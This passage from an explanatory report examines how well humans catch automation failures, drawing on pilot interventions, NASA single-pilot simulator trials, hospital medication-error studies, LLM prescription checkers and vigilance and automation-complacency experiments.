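Pilots would break even if only one intervention in 157,000 averted an accident. That rate is low, and the true break-even rate is even lower for two reasons. First, some of the 310 accidents began with problems that pilots failed to catch, and these would have happened without pilots too. If they made up half of the total, pilots would break even at about one in 315,000. Second, the calculation leaves out every save that did not involve a malfunction, such as avoiding a storm or questioning a controller's wrong instruction.

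Nobody knows the true fraction, mainly because crews respond to almost every malfunction that needs a response, so there is no group of similar flights on which everyone ignored the fault. The closest substitute is the malfunctions that crews handled badly. In the LOSA archive, about 13% of threats from the aircraft itself led to a crew error. If the same share applied to the 48.8 million flights, crews mishandled about 6.3 million malfunctions in ten years. Even if all 388 accidents came from that group, fewer than one in 16,000 mishandled malfunctions ended in an accident. Most malfunctions therefore seem unlikely to cause an accident even when crews mishandle them. This doesn't show what would happen if nobody responded at all, because crews who missed a checklist were still flying the aircraft.

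The fraction also depends on what would replace the pilot. Many faults in today's airliners require a person to select a backup system, but engineers could automate some of those steps. An intervention might therefore count as a save if the alternative is an existing aircraft with an empty cockpit, but not if it is an aircraft designed to fly itself.

### Removing a pilot in the simulator

NASA and the FAA tried to measure the human contribution by experiment. They recruited 18 two-pilot crews from five airlines to fly a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. On some flights, both pilots were at the controls. On others, one pilot rested, unable to see or hear the cockpit, and could not return until two minutes after a call for help. In a third arrangement, one pilot flew alone. The researchers tested six kinds of failure. The two described here were each run six times under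 each arrangement.

The first was a hydraulic leak that disconnected one autopilot, but the pilots could switch to another. Kramer and colleagues found that crews missing a pilot took about three times as long as full crews to start the correct checklist. For the crews with a resting pilot, most of the delay was a two-minute wait that the researchers had imposed. All 18 runs ended in a safe landing.

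Two of the lone pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One selected the wrong autopilot mode and lost almost 2,000 feet in about 20 seconds before noticing. The other had permission to descend, but the aircraft began descending without his input while he was working through the checklist. He let it lose 12,000 feet over nearly ten minutes before he engaged the working autopilot. A second pilot would have had a good chance of noticing either descent.

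However, a second person can also introduce errors. One captain returned from his rest, found the checklist already open, and assumed that the first officer had completed the early steps. He skipped the instruction to switch off the hydraulic pumps, one of which was overheating and could have burned out or started a fire.

Etherington, Kramer and colleagues describe a much harder test in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*. Both electrical generators failed, which shut down the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the displays on the right-hand side. The battery guaranteed only 30 minutes of power for the remaining main instruments. Pilots had to fly by hand at night, usually in bad weather, and land without landing lights.

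Half of the full crews found and used the nearby airport with the best weather. All six lone pilots turned back to Denver, where conditions were poor, without looking for a better airport. One lone pilot forgot to extend the flaps and landed at 200 knots instead of the normal speed of about 140. His aircraft ran off the side of the runway, and so did the aircraft of one crew whose second pilot had been resting. Both got back onto the runway before stopping. But no crew managed the cabin pressure properly, and every approach was unstable at some point below 1,000 feet.

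*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018), a summary of NASA's overall report, says the researchers concluded that everyone landed safely.

 That is a generous description of a test in which two aircraft left the runway and three pilots landed hard enough to collapse tyres.

All 18 landings after the generator failure were still saves in one sense, because the failure disabled the autopilot and a 737 with no pilot aboard could not have landed. The amber light required a pilot far less, and an average over all malfunctions hides that difference. But the experiment measured the value of a second pilot in a cockpit designed for two. It did not compare pilots with an aircraft designed to fly without them, which would presumably have more backup power and an autopilot that kept working.

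The study is limited even as a measure of the second pilot's value. Each arrangement had six runs, so one bad landing could change the results, and the difference in how accurately crews followed the approach path was not statistically significant. Pilots may also have been more alert than usual because they knew they were in an experiment. Still, the study shows specific ways a second pilot helps, and these matter for current proposals to allow single-pilot airline flights. In *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2025) examine the risks of such flights. They note that flying alone is common in military and general aviation but new to commercial air transport.

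### Safety-II and its difficulties

The NASA work on successful flights draws on the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who distinguishes two ways of thinking about safety. In what he calls Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, so analysts look for the causes of failures and remove them. In Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right, so analysts study everyday work. Hollnagel argues that things go right partly because people keep adjusting what they do to the conditions they find, since procedures can't cover every situation.

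Actual work can differ from the written plan. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4% kept fully to the published arrival route and its altitude limits. They point out that nobody knows why the rest deviated. Some crews may have been sensibly avoiding storms, but flight tracks alone don't show which deviations were good adjustments and which were careless.

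This points to a weakness in learning from success. If every flight that lands safely counts as going right, risky habits count as successes too, including the unstable approaches that crews continued. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge the problem and want researchers to identify behaviour that is desirable whatever the outcome. The example of the rejected takeoff shows that this is difficult in practice.

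Audit data also give some reason to doubt that departures from procedure usually help. The Flight Safety Foundation reports Klinect's finding that crews made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors on flights with no deliberate departures from procedure, 3.9 on flights with one, and 7.5 on flights with two or more. Careless crews may do more of both, so the figures don't prove that deliberate departures cause errors. A deliberate shortcut is also different from the thoughtful adjustment that Hollnagel has in mind. Still, anyone who claims that flexibility keeps flights safe has to explain this correlation.

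Another objection is that routine flights may reveal little about rare failures. Observers could have watched many 737 MAX flights before October 2018 without learning how a crew would respond to MCAS, because the angle-of-attack sensor would have been working. Holbrook and colleagues accept that studying accidents is still necessary and present the two approaches as complementary. That position is more defensible than treating Safety-II as a replacement for accident research.

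Several projects have tried to collect successes directly. Air traffic services in Britain and Ireland have used a survey in which observers look for good habits, such as listening actively and scanning displays regularly. NASA interviewed 21 airline pilots about unexpected events they had dealt with, and also surveyed control tower staff. According to Holbrook's presentation, 92% of the controllers said they showed resilience at work at least once a day. This is weak evidence of safety because the controllers were rating themselves on a quality most people would like to have. The Flight Safety Foundation lists a project called Learning From All Operations among its current resources.

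NASA's analysis of flight recordings comes closer to identifying a catch. The researchers used 1,000 flights, half of which were going too fast at 1,000 feet during descent, to train an algorithm to identify which earlier conditions tended to precede the excess speed. They then looked for flights that had those conditions but slowed down in time. In one case the crew had selected a new speed, and in another they had reduced the rate of descent. The algorithm's prediction serves as an estimate of what would have happened if the crew hadn't acted, which ordinary audits can't provide. But the algorithm predicts excess speed, not accidents, so it can't show how many of the 48.8 million interventions prevented an accident.

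## Hospital studies of clinicians intercepting and introducing medication errors

Researchers can tell more easily in a hospital than in a cockpit what would have happened if nobody had stepped in, because doctors order drugs in writing before patients receive them. If a doctor orders ten times the right dose and a nurse stops it, the record can show both the mistake and the correction. It can also show when a correct order led to a wrong dose later, so researchers can count both the errors clinicians caught and the errors they introduced.

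A drug goes through four stages in a hospital. A doctor orders it, someone transcribes the order onto the patient's medication record, the pharmacy dispenses the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient (administration). Everyone after the doctor has a chance to notice an earlier mistake. Before hospitals automated these stages, clinicians mostly checked each other's work.

### 334 errors in two hospitals

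In *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995) studied 11 units of two large Boston hospitals for six months in 1993. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least daily, asked staff about mistakes and read every patient's record. The researchers counted only errors that had injured or could have injured a patient, and found 334 errors behind 264 incidents. Doctors had entered only about 12% of the faulty orders by computer, so the results are a rough baseline from before automation.

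| Stage | Errors | Intercepted | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordering** | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| **Transcription** | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| **Dispensing** | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| **Administration** | 126 | 2 | 2% |
| **All stages** | 334 | 91 | 27% |

Nurses made 86% of the interceptions and pharmacists 12%. Nurses caught 55 of the 63 intercepted ordering errors, and pharmacists caught the other eight. *Medication Administration Safety* (2008), a handbook chapter from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites the same study as showing that pharmacists intercepted 70% of doctors' ordering errors. This probably misstates another result, that staff of all kinds intercepted 35 of the 50 wrong doses that doctors ordered (70%).

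Leape and colleagues counted both introducing an error and failing to catch one as errors. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, they counted three errors, one for the doctor who ordered it and one each for the pharmacist and the nurse who failed to catch it, because all three could have prevented the overdose.

Staff who handled orders after the doctor also introduced many errors of their own. With 264 incidents and only 130 ordering errors, at least 134 incidents must have begun at a later stage, more than the 91 errors that people intercepted. Patients would not necessarily have been safer without pharmacists and nurses, since someone has to prepare the drug and give it. But the figures suggest that each additional person who handles a drug brings new mistakes as well as new checks.

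Both kinds of failure were rare. Patients on these units received about 700,000 doses during the study, so serious errors occurred about five times in every 10,000 doses.

### Why errors at the bedside get through

A pharmacist and a nurse usually have a chance to catch an ordering error, but nobody routinely checks the nurse who gives the drug. Leape and colleagues noted that most nurses worked alone most of the time. Staff intercepted only two of the 34 wrong doses that arose at administration, compared with 70% of those that arose at ordering. They also have less time to catch an administration error, because a patient can swallow a tablet within seconds, while an order may wait hours before anyone acts on it.

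Nurses were good at catching some mistakes made by others. They stopped ten orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, but gave such drugs to five other patients. If no other such orders reached them, they caught two-thirds.

The 2% interception rate for administration is probably too low. A nurse who picks up the wrong vial, notices and puts it back may never mention it. The rate also excludes errors that someone corrects after the patient receives the drug. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a nurse who gave an excessive dose of insulin and only then checked the records. She measured the patient's blood sugar, gave concentrated glucose and probably prevented serious harm.

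In 1993, infusion pumps and similar drug-delivery equipment already accounted for 16 of the 126 administration errors. One hospital had eight types of pump. A nurse who sets the wrong rate on a pump introduces an error, as the Airbus crews did with their descents.

### What pharmacists catch

For six weeks in early 2019, pharmacists at 11 American hospitals recorded the prescribing errors they caught while checking doctors' orders (Cabri, Barsegyan and colleagues, 2021). They intercepted 7,187 errors, and the median hospital had 39 per 1,000 patient days. Reviewers judged that 46.6% of the errors could have caused serious harm and that another 2.4% could have been life-threatening.

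One of the potentially life-threatening errors was in a change to an insulin order. The dose was meant to drop from 18 units to 16, but the new order was for 16 units per kilogram of body weight, or 984 units. A pharmacist noticed the error and had it corrected.

Most of the potentially serious errors would probably have done no harm. To estimate how much money the pharmacists had saved, Cabri and colleagues assumed that 2.6% of the serious and life-threatening errors would have led to an injury, or about 92 of 3,524. They called this assumption conservative, but even at double that rate, about 95% of the intercepted errors would not have caused an injury. Some of NASA's 48.8 million managed malfunctions might also have caused no harm if no one had intervened.

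The count also can't show how good pharmacists are at catching errors, because nobody counted the ones they missed. Rates at individual hospitals ranged from 4 to 87 per 1,000 patient days. A hospital's rate might be low because its doctors were careful, its pharmacists were inattentive, or its pharmacists were too busy to fill in a voluntary form. Cabri and colleagues also included only corrections that doctors accepted, so the data omit correct orders that a pharmacist wrongly challenged and the doctor kept. The study provides the number of catches, but not the break-even rule's *d*, the share of errors caught, or *f*, the share of correct orders spoiled.

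Pharmacists can correctly notice a problem with an order and still make it worse while trying to fix it. In a case that AHRQ describes, the computer's default schedule would have delayed an antibiotic by four hours. The pharmacist tried to override the schedule, but the computer then moved the start date to the next day, and the delay grew to 25 hours.

According to AHRQ's handbook, studies have attributed anywhere from 3% to 79% of medication errors to prescribing. It also cites a suggestion by David Bates, who worked on the Boston study, that for every medication error that harms a patient there are about 100 that don't, most of them undetected. Some catches also go unrecorded. If a nurse questioned a mistaken telephone order and the doctor changed it before she wrote it down, the Boston researchers would have had no record of the error or the catch.

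### Electronic ordering and bar codes

With electronic ordering, a doctor enters the prescription on a computer, which sends it to the pharmacy and the nurse. Nobody has to copy it out or decipher handwriting, and the software can reject an order that lacks a dose or a schedule. Bates and colleagues (1998) measured the effect at one of the two Boston hospitals. Serious errors that nobody intercepted fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient days. Preventable injuries fell by only 17%, which could easily have been due to chance.

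Bar-code scanning checks drug administration, the stage at which people had caught almost nothing. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and the software compares both with the order. Poon and colleagues (2010) had observers watch nurses give about 14,000 doses at the same Boston hospital, on units with and without scanning. Errors other than wrong timing affected 11.5% of doses without scanning and 6.8% with it. The observers recorded the errors, so the figures don't depend on nurses reporting their own mistakes.

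Computers also made new errors possible. Koppel and colleagues (2005) studied a widely used ordering system at an American teaching hospital and described 22 ways it made mistakes more likely. Some doctors mistook the quantities in which the pharmacy stocked a drug for recommended doses. The system also spread a patient's drugs over several screens, which made it hard to see everything the patient was taking. The study relied largely on interviews, observation and a survey of junior doctors, and did not measure whether the system caused more errors than it prevented.

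Cabri and colleagues cite other examples, such as ordering for the wrong patient while switching between charts. The same mistake was possible on paper, but a doctor writing at the bedside was less likely to have the wrong chart open.

A scanner can confirm a match even when the patient is wearing the wrong wristband. *Computerization can create safety hazards* (McDonald, 2006) describes a hospital that gave a diabetic patient the wristband of someone admitted at the same time. Each item matched the wristband, but the diabetic patient's very high blood sugar result went into the other person's record, and that person almost received a possibly fatal dose of insulin.

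Nurses sometimes bypass scanning because it stops them from giving a correct drug, for example when the bar code is torn or when the pharmacy has sent two 20-milligram tablets and the scanner will accept only one of 40 milligrams. These workarounds correct a mistake by the machine. Some nurses have also stuck spare copies of patients' bar codes on carts or door frames so they can scan a patient without going to the bed. This removes the protection against treating the wrong person, while the hospital's log still shows a successful scan.

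Dispensing cabinets on the wards have a similar weakness. A nurse can override the cabinet and take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked and approved the order. This is useful in an emergency, but *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review of research on the cabinets, reports that staff also do it when nothing is urgent.

### The alerts that doctors dismiss

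Ordering software can warn about allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites override rates for drug-interaction alerts of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%.

Those figures are less alarming than they sound, because overriding an alert is a mistake only if the alert was worth following. The same review describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor there could have correctly dismissed about 44 of every 48 alerts, but a doctor clicking through them quickly could easily have dismissed the other four too. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

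Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors in outpatient clinics overrode about 53% of alerts, and reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. On these figures, roughly a quarter of all alerts ended in an inappropriate override. Hospitals' own logs are less informative because, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, override reports don't always record the reason for an override or whether an error followed.

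Doctors seem to override drug alerts more often when the patient has taken a similar drug before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, published in 2025, examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the drugs' breakdown. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), but the rate was 60% when the patient had already taken such a painkiller and 4% otherwise. Many doctors may have reasoned that the patient had tolerated the drug before, which is relevant evidence but doesn't prove that the next course will be safe.

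An alert's design also affects how often it stops a prescription. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged and warnings stopped 54%. Reminders stopped only 1%, so they provided almost no protection, even when they were correct. Part of the difference presumably comes from how hard the software made it to continue past each type of alert, so the figures don't show that doctors judged the mandatory alerts more carefully.

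Making every alert mandatory would bring back the problem of spoiled orders, since many alerts are wrong or trivial. Hospitals must choose which ones doctors may dismiss, and some have chosen badly. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory reports older tests in which nearly nine in ten pharmacy systems let users override warnings about unsafe orders, usually by pressing a single key. Only 40% of the systems warned about an order to inject the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal fluid, a mistake that has killed patients.

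### An experiment with wrong and missing alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested false warnings and missing warnings on 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student used a simulated system to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient and others that were safe.

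For three of the patients, the software gave no alerts and the students knew it was not checking. For another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous drug. For the rest, it failed to warn about the dangerous drug and gave a false warning about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but sometimes wrong, and to always check them against the system's built-in drug reference.

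| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong and missing alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed the dangerous drug** | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| **Withheld a safe drug** | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped the students a great deal. Without any software, students missed about 49% of the dangerous drugs. They missed 78% when the software failed to flag a danger it was supposed to detect, so the missing alert seems to account for about 29 percentage points. Most students also followed a false alert, although the reference that would have disproved it was available on the same screen.

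Counting both kinds of error, the students made about 0.57 errors per patient with no alerts, 0.14 with correct alerts and 1.42 with wrong and missing ones. At these rates, the software would on average do more harm than good only if it failed on more than about a third of patients. That break-even point, a reliability of about two-thirds, is close to the 70–75% threshold reported for automated aids generally.

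The calculation treats missing a dangerous drug and withholding a safe one as equally bad. It also assumes people check a reliable system as often as an unreliable one. The students saw the system fail as often as it succeeded, and doctors who had seen only correct alerts for months might well check less. On the other hand, Lyell and colleagues tested students who mostly rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair and knew that no patient was at risk. Experienced doctors might have noticed more of the dangers unaided.

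The students also overrode correct warnings for 8.3% of patients, often explaining that the patient regularly took the drug or that it treated the patient's condition. Doctors could give the same reasons for overriding an incorrect alert.

### Thirty-eight and a half antibiotic tablets

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease went into the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital for a routine bowel examination. He needed one tablet of an antibiotic he took regularly, but staff gave him 38½. Robert Wachter, a doctor at UCSF, reconstructed the case in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*.

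The overdose began with an attempt to correct a minor discrepancy. According to Wachter, the resident, a junior doctor training in paediatrics, had ordered a dose based on the boy's weight, and it came to slightly more than one tablet. The pharmacist asked her to re-enter it as 160 milligrams, exactly one tablet. She typed 160, but the order screen was set to milligrams per kilogram, the usual unit for children. The boy weighed a little under 39 kilograms, so the software multiplied the dose by nearly 39. (EyeWorld, an eye surgeons' magazine, attributes this entry to the pharmacist, but Wachter's own account, which Telecare Aware's *Weekend Must Read* quotes, begins with "a young physician".)

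This error resembles the one with 984 units of insulin, but here nobody caught it. The resident dismissed the computer's warning about the dose. O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, a book extract, explains that alerts were a constant nuisance to her. Even ordering a common fever medicine for a child every four hours triggered one. The pharmacist, who had to approve every order for a child at the hospital, then dismissed a warning too. Both alerts were correct, so both dismissals were false overrides.

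The order then went to a dispensing robot, which UCSF had installed in 2010 for $7 million. The hospital's chief executive had welcomed it as an important step towards "eliminating the potential for human error", according to the technology blog Rough Type. The robot packed the tablets as ordered, but using it had removed a person who might have caught the error. Skeptical Scalpel (2015), a doctor's blog, argues that 20 years earlier a pharmacist counting out the tablets would probably have questioned the order. That seems likely, because 38½ tablets look wrong in the hand, while the number on a screen may not.

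The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed high to the nurse and that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the first tablet, and the computer confirmed the dose. The boy took all the tablets and later had a seizure, but he recovered.

The scan confirmed only that the tablets matched the order, but the nurse needed to know whether the order made sense. The scan relied on the same wrong entry, so it did not provide the second opinion it seemed to. The nuclear warning officers of 1979 and 1980 had a better check because they could compare warnings against independent sensors.

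The boy was less protected than the number of checks suggested. If an error has to pass four independent checks and each catches half of the errors that reach it, only about one in 16 will get through. But neither the robot nor the scanner checked whether the dose was appropriate, so they gave no protection against this error. The human checks were also not fully independent, because a pharmacist may relax knowing that a nurse will check later, and a nurse may relax knowing that a pharmacist has already approved the order.

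Responsibility is similarly hard to divide. The resident introduced the error on a screen that made it easy to make. She and the pharmacist overrode correct warnings because they had learned from using the software that its warnings were usually trivial. The nurse had doubts, but the scan apparently reassured her and she did not catch the error. As on the Vincennes, different people would still have been working with the same design.

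### AI that checks prescriptions

Hospitals are now testing large language models as prescription checkers. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a small model at a hospital in China. They gave it the official package leaflet for each drug and had it review 213 past outpatient prescriptions, 62 of which experienced pharmacists had independently judged inappropriate.

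Two junior pharmacists then reviewed every prescription, each with the AI's findings for a different half. They found 34 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions (55%) without the AI and 61 (98%) with it. Their average time per prescription fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12 with the AI.

The study also reports how the AI performed alone, so the break-even rule can be applied directly. The AI flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and 15 appropriate ones. The pharmacists corrected ten of the 15 false alarms and accepted the other five, but they also dismissed one correct alert. With ten catches and one false override, the pharmacists reduced the number of errors from 15 to six.

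But the ten catches spared doctors and patients unnecessary queries, whereas the false override let a bad prescription through. If missing a bad prescription is more than ten times worse than querying a good one, the AI alone did better in this sample. Because there was only one false override, the result could easily be different in another 213 prescriptions.

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested a similar arrangement across 16 medical specialties. Liu and colleagues report that in that study, too, a person and a model together detected more medication errors than either did alone. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single hospital or model, though both studies took place outside the ordinary pressure of a ward.

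Liu and colleagues' sample also had an unusually high rate of inappropriate prescriptions, 29%. At that rate, about 80% of the AI's alerts were correct. They calculate that if only 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate, about 35% of alerts would be correct. Pharmacists would then have to dismiss most alerts as false alarms, much as doctors already do. The sample also contained no dangerous drug interactions, although catching these is a large part of a checker's purpose.

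The AI missed none of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, so the pharmacists never had to catch an error it had failed to flag, the situation in which Lyell and colleagues' students did worst. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that busy pharmacists might look less closely at unflagged prescriptions, and recommend auditing them regularly. The time savings make this concern more serious, because a pharmacist who spends half as long on each prescription has less time to find what the AI missed.

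## Experiments on noticing a machine's silent failure

Many machines fail silently, so the operator has to notice without help. An alarm may not sound, an autopilot may stop holding its altitude, or an AI that helps a pharmacist review prescriptions may miss a bad one. Accident and hospital records seldom show how often people notice these failures, so psychologists have made machines fail on purpose in the laboratory and counted how many failures people detected. When people made mistakes in these experiments, it was almost always by missing a failure.

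### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 steps, and the volunteer had to report each skip.

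*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews from the US National Research Council, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then more slowly. In later experiments the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective visual attention reflects this research.

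Volunteers also missed many signals at the start of a watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, reproduces results from three laboratories. Over the watch, the share of signals detected fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from roughly 70% to a little over 50% in the other two. In all three, the initial miss rate was larger than the later increase, so shorter shifts would have removed only the smaller part of the problem.

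A half-hour break restored performance completely. Some of Mackworth's volunteers had to wait for a telephone call, which came after an hour and in which they were urged to try harder. They detected more skips after the call, though waiting for it had made them worse overall. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement, since urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to the 2025 history. It also didn't help to tell volunteers to expect more signals while a second display showed an aircraft in a danger zone.

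### Why people miss rare signals

A person who detects fewer signals may have become worse at distinguishing them from the background, started demanding stronger evidence before reporting one, or stopped looking. Researchers have argued about these explanations since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people demand stronger evidence as a watch goes on, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they become worse at distinguishing signals from the background. The National Research Council chapter favours the demand for stronger evidence as the explanation for most tasks and limits true losses of perception to very demanding ones.

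People also seem to raise their threshold for reporting a signal when signals are rare. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed volunteers a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. Such rows made up between 2% and 36% of the total. When these rows were rarer, volunteers detected a smaller share of them and gave fewer false alarms.

Some of this is sensible. In the terms of the break-even rule, an ideal observer who wanted to make as few errors as possible would choose the threshold that maximises

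*p·d* − (1 − *p*)·*f*,

where *p* is now the share of events that are signals. Suppose that a typical signal is two standard deviations stronger than the background. If 36% of events are signals, the best threshold detects 76% of them and gives a false alarm on 10% of the other events. If only 2% are signals, the best threshold detects just 17%, with almost no false alarms. The observer's eyesight is the same in both cases.

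That threshold is wrong if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. If a miss did 49 times as much harm, an operator using the best threshold would detect 84% of the rare signals and raise a false alarm on 16% of the other events. An operator who has learned over months that the machine almost never fails may settle on a threshold that keeps total errors low but misses the rare failures that do the most harm.

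One result in the chapter supports this explanation. People who trained with frequent signals did better in later tests than people who trained with rare ones, however common the signals were in the test. Both groups apparently kept the expectations they had formed in training.

Professional searchers miss rare targets too. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites an undercover test in which airport screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. Rarity may not be the only reason, because undercover testers can also hide the items well.

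### Boredom or overload

Psychologists disagree about why people's performance declines during long watches, and their theories suggest opposite remedies. According to underload theories, monotony lets the mind wander. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cite evidence that people report more unrelated thoughts as a session continues and do better when the task is more varied or engaging. Overload theories hold that watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity. Performance falls faster on harder tasks and after lost sleep, which supports this view. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* adds that people find these tasks tiring and stressful, which the earliest boredom theories could not explain.

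Experiments that increase the workload have produced conflicting results. Jerison had people watch three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues had people monitor 6 to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed signals throughout. A more recent experiment found a decline under light and heavy loads but not under a moderate load, though Hemmerich and colleagues note that this pattern does not always replicate.

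One compromise is that people keep the same mental capacity throughout but gradually lose control over where they direct it. This would explain how a task can be both boring and tiring, but few researchers have tested it. For someone supervising a machine, it also matters whether any extra work involves the display, because work elsewhere may relieve boredom while drawing attention away from the machine.

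### When a machine does the watching

Mackworth's volunteers only had to watch the pointer, whereas operators of automated systems usually have other work and leave most of the monitoring to a machine. Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and his colleagues recreated these conditions in a flight simulation on a personal computer.

Volunteers used a joystick to keep a target centred and managed the fuel in several tanks, while an automatic system monitored four gauges. When a gauge went out of range, the system normally lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the system failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

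Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults in four half-hour sessions, with 16 faults every ten minutes. For half of them, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 of the 16 faults handled (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected people who had a system with constant reliability to form an early opinion of it and stop questioning that opinion.

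*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported this comparison and a second experiment in which volunteers had no other tasks.

| Volunteer's work | System's reliability | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| **Gauges, steering and fuel** | Constant | 33% |
| **Gauges, steering and fuel** | Alternating | 82% |
| **Gauges only** | Constant or alternating | Nearly all |

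The difference between constant and alternating reliability became substantial after about 20 minutes. During practice, the volunteers had also detected most faults when they did all three tasks without automation. So the low detection rate appeared when busy people used automation with constant reliability, and did not come from the workload or the automation alone.

The instructions may account for part of the 33%. The researchers told volunteers to concentrate on steering and fuel because the system would watch the gauges. They also said the system was not completely reliable and needed supervision. A volunteer who rarely looked at the gauges was therefore partly following instructions, but this doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, since both received the same instructions.

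More surprisingly, detection did not differ significantly between constant systems that failed twice every ten minutes and those that failed seven times. Vigilance research would predict better detection of the more frequent failures. But each of these subgroups probably contained only about six people, so the experiment could have revealed only a large difference.

For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the system off without warning, so the volunteers had to detect every fault themselves. Those who had worked with the constant system began to detect more faults but still detected fewer than the others.

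If people detect 33% of the failures of a system that is always 87.5% reliable, the two together deal with about 92% of faults. The alternating system averaged only about 72% reliability, but with people detecting 82% of its failures, the two together deal with about 95%. Making a machine more reliable can therefore lead to more missed faults overall if the operator stops checking. This isn't a reason to design less reliable machines, because a machine that dealt with 99% of faults by itself would do better than either pair.

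An earlier experiment found no complacency. In 1989 Thackray and Touchstone gave people a simulated air traffic control task with a computer aid that sometimes failed to warn of conflicts between aircraft. People with the aid detected the conflicts it missed about as well as people without it. This result fits the later experiments, because the volunteers had no other task to draw them away from the display.

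Returning the task to people from time to time also seems to help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored automation better when the system did this, whether according to a fixed model or in response to their performance. Bainbridge had similarly proposed a short period of manual control in each shift.

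### A single failure

People who see several failures in ten minutes have good reason to expect another. To better match real work, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had the automatic system fail only once in a 30-minute session. One group performed all three flight tasks, another only watched the engine gauges, and a third did a simple vigilance task.

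About half of the people with three tasks noticed the failure. People with the same workload but no automation were better at noticing engine faults. In both the three-task group and the simple vigilance group, fewer people noticed the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than when it came in the first ten. The people who only watched the gauges did equally well in both periods.

Molloy and Parasuraman therefore found that a person can begin to overlook a machine's failures within half an hour, without ever having seen it fail. Their experiment does not show that detection keeps getting worse as failures become rarer. The detection rate of one half was higher than the 33% in the earlier experiment, where failures were frequent, but the two designs differ too much for a direct comparison.

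### Practice, personality and trust

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concluded that experts as well as beginners become complacent and that simple practice does not overcome the problem. Ordinary practice may even encourage complacency, because on most days the machine works and an operator who doesn't check it suffers no penalty.

*Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment by Riley that also involved professionals. Volunteers could hand a simple sorting task to an automatic system whenever they wished. When Riley tested pilots, a third of them kept using the system throughout a period when it was failing. They may not have noticed the failure, or they may have noticed it and decided that the system would recover, which would be a problem of judgement rather than attention.

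How much people say they trust a machine is only weakly related to whether they stop watching it. Wickens reports in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* that the correlation between trust in a machine and actual dependence on it is usually positive but often low. People may rely on a machine they distrust because they have too much to do, or do a task by hand because they enjoy it, even though they trust the machine. An organisation therefore can't find out whether its operators are monitoring a system properly by asking how much they trust it.

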